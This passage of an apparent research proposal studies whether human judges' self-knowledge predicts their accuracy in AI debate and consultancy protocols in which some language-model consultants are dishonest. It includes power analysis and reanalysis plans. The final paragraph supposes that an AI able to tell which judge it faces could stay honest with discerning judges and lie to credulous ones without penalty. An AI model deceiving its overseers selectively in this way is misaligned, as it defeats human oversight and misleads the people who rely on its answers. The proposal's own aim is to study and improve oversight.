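The proposed study would recruit 200 people and begin with a baseline task of 400 short items, split evenly over two days. Each item would give two brief opposing arguments about an unfamiliar fact. Participants would pick a side and state a probability, without feedback. Researchers would pilot the items to keep them similar in difficulty, with about 80% of answers right. The task would give each person two scores, an M-ratio for self-knowledge and a d′ for skill. Researchers would compare scores from the two days to see how reliable each measure is.

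Anyone who fails the comprehension checks or abandons the baseline would leave at this point. The rest would each judge 20 debates and 20 consultancies, with language models as advisers. Ten of the consultants would be honest and ten dishonest. Judges should decide when to stop asking questions, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment, so that self-knowledge can affect the verdict. A computer would randomize which protocol comes first and which of two question sets goes with it. At ten minutes per verdict, the whole study would take about 1,800 hours of participants' time, close to the 1,700 hours of online research that Recchia and colleagues asked for.

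The main analysis would add the two baseline scores to the model with the judge-by-protocol term:

logit Pr(verdict is right) = β₀ + β₁ protocol + β₂ self-knowledge + β₃ skill + β₄ (self-knowledge × protocol) + u + s × protocol + v + r × protocol

The hypothesis is that β₂ is positive, meaning that of two equally skilled people, the one who better knows when they are right will judge more accurately. Because d′ is a noisy measure of skill, the researchers should also use the two days' scores to correct for measurement error. Otherwise, β₂ could include some of the effect of skill that d′ doesn't capture.

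Suppose that judges' true accuracy varies by 5 points, self-knowledge correlates 0.5 with it, and the M-ratio has the reliability of 0.42 that Rahnev found across days. The study would then have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the link, or less if self-knowledge and skill overlap. If the true correlation is only 0.3, the chance falls below 40%. The study would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting whether self-knowledge matters more in one protocol than the other (β₄), even if the effect is fairly large.

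A non-significant result would therefore not be enough to reject the hypothesis. Before they start, the researchers should name the smallest effect that would matter, for example 1.5 points of accuracy for each standard deviation of the test score. The 95% interval would extend about 1.2 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would rule out a 1.5-point effect. It would also mean that picking the top fifth of candidates by this test raises accuracy by less than 2 points. That result would count against the hypothesis in the form that matters to a developer choosing judges, as would a link between score and accuracy that disappears once the model includes skill.

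Two checks would show whether a null result is credible. If the M-ratios from the two days barely agree, the measure is too unreliable to test the hypothesis. If even baseline skill doesn't predict who judges well, the baseline items are probably too unlike debates for any score from them to be informative.

The study should also record what would happen if each judge gave an expert the half of their cases they felt least confident about. A judge's self-knowledge could easily predict that result even if it doesn't predict the judge's accuracy.

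### Data that already exist

Some of the questions don't need new participants.

| Released data | What a reanalysis could test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues: 106 people, 48 questions, three ratings of each | Whether a person's self-knowledge on half the questions predicts their accuracy on the other half | People's accuracy hardly differed |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*: 51 people who judged under both protocols | Whether debate's advantage remains when the same 51 people supply both sides of the comparison | Consultancy came first |
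| Carro and colleagues: 507 people, one debate or consultancy each | Whether the difference between protocols survives adjustment for first answers and beliefs | No measure of individual self-knowledge |
| Liu and colleagues: 369 people, one debate each | Whether reading speed relates to accuracy or to being swayed by rhetoric | One verdict each, on four stories |

Recchia and colleagues' data are the best place to start, because everyone answered the same questions. People's final confidence ratings are more usable for measuring self-knowledge than their first ratings, which they gave before seeing GPT-4's answer, because their first answers were barely better than guesses. A researcher could split the 48 questions in half at random, calculate the gap between each person's confidence when right and when wrong on one half, test whether it predicts their accuracy on the other, and repeat this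 for many splits. Both halves would still come from the same protocol, though, and a weak result would mean little with 24 questions in each.

### Whether average accuracy is enough

A developer might object that studies don't need to control for differences between judges if their participants resemble the people who will judge in practice. The average accuracy in the study would then be the accuracy to expect, whatever mixture of skill, attention and self-knowledge produced it.

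Someone choosing between two protocols doesn't need to know why one did better in a study if they will hire judges from the same pool as the study, pay them the same and use every verdict. But the study needs enough judges, because ten people may not resemble the pool they came from.

The reply fails when the developer's mix of judges differs from the study's. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 16 points for people with good self-knowledge and by 4 for everyone else. A study with equal numbers of each will report a gain of 10 points. If only a fifth of the deployed judges have good self-knowledge, the gain will be about 6. A developer also can't use average accuracy to decide whether to pass doubtful cases to an expert, as the hypothetical judges A and B show.

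A more fundamental objection is that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of a protocol in the first place. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a protocol in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Accuracy would be excellent with today's mostly truthful models, although there would be no oversight at all. They propose to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

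agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false),

where p_true is the probability the judge gives the AI's answer when the AI argues for the true one, and p_false is the same when it argues for the false one. A judge who gives 0.8 and 0.6 produces a difference of 0.29. The judge who always believes the AI produces 0, which correctly indicates that the AI has no reason to be honest.

Differences between judges matter for this measure too. A credulous judge might give 0.9 to any answer, while a discerning one gives 0.9 to true answers and 0.3 to false ones. Their scores are 0 and 1.10, for an average of 0.55. If the AI can't tell which judge it is facing, the average describes its incentive well, and the developer's reply holds. If it can tell, perhaps from the way they ask questions, it can be honest with the discerning judge and lie to the credulous one without penalty, even though the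 average is still 0.55.
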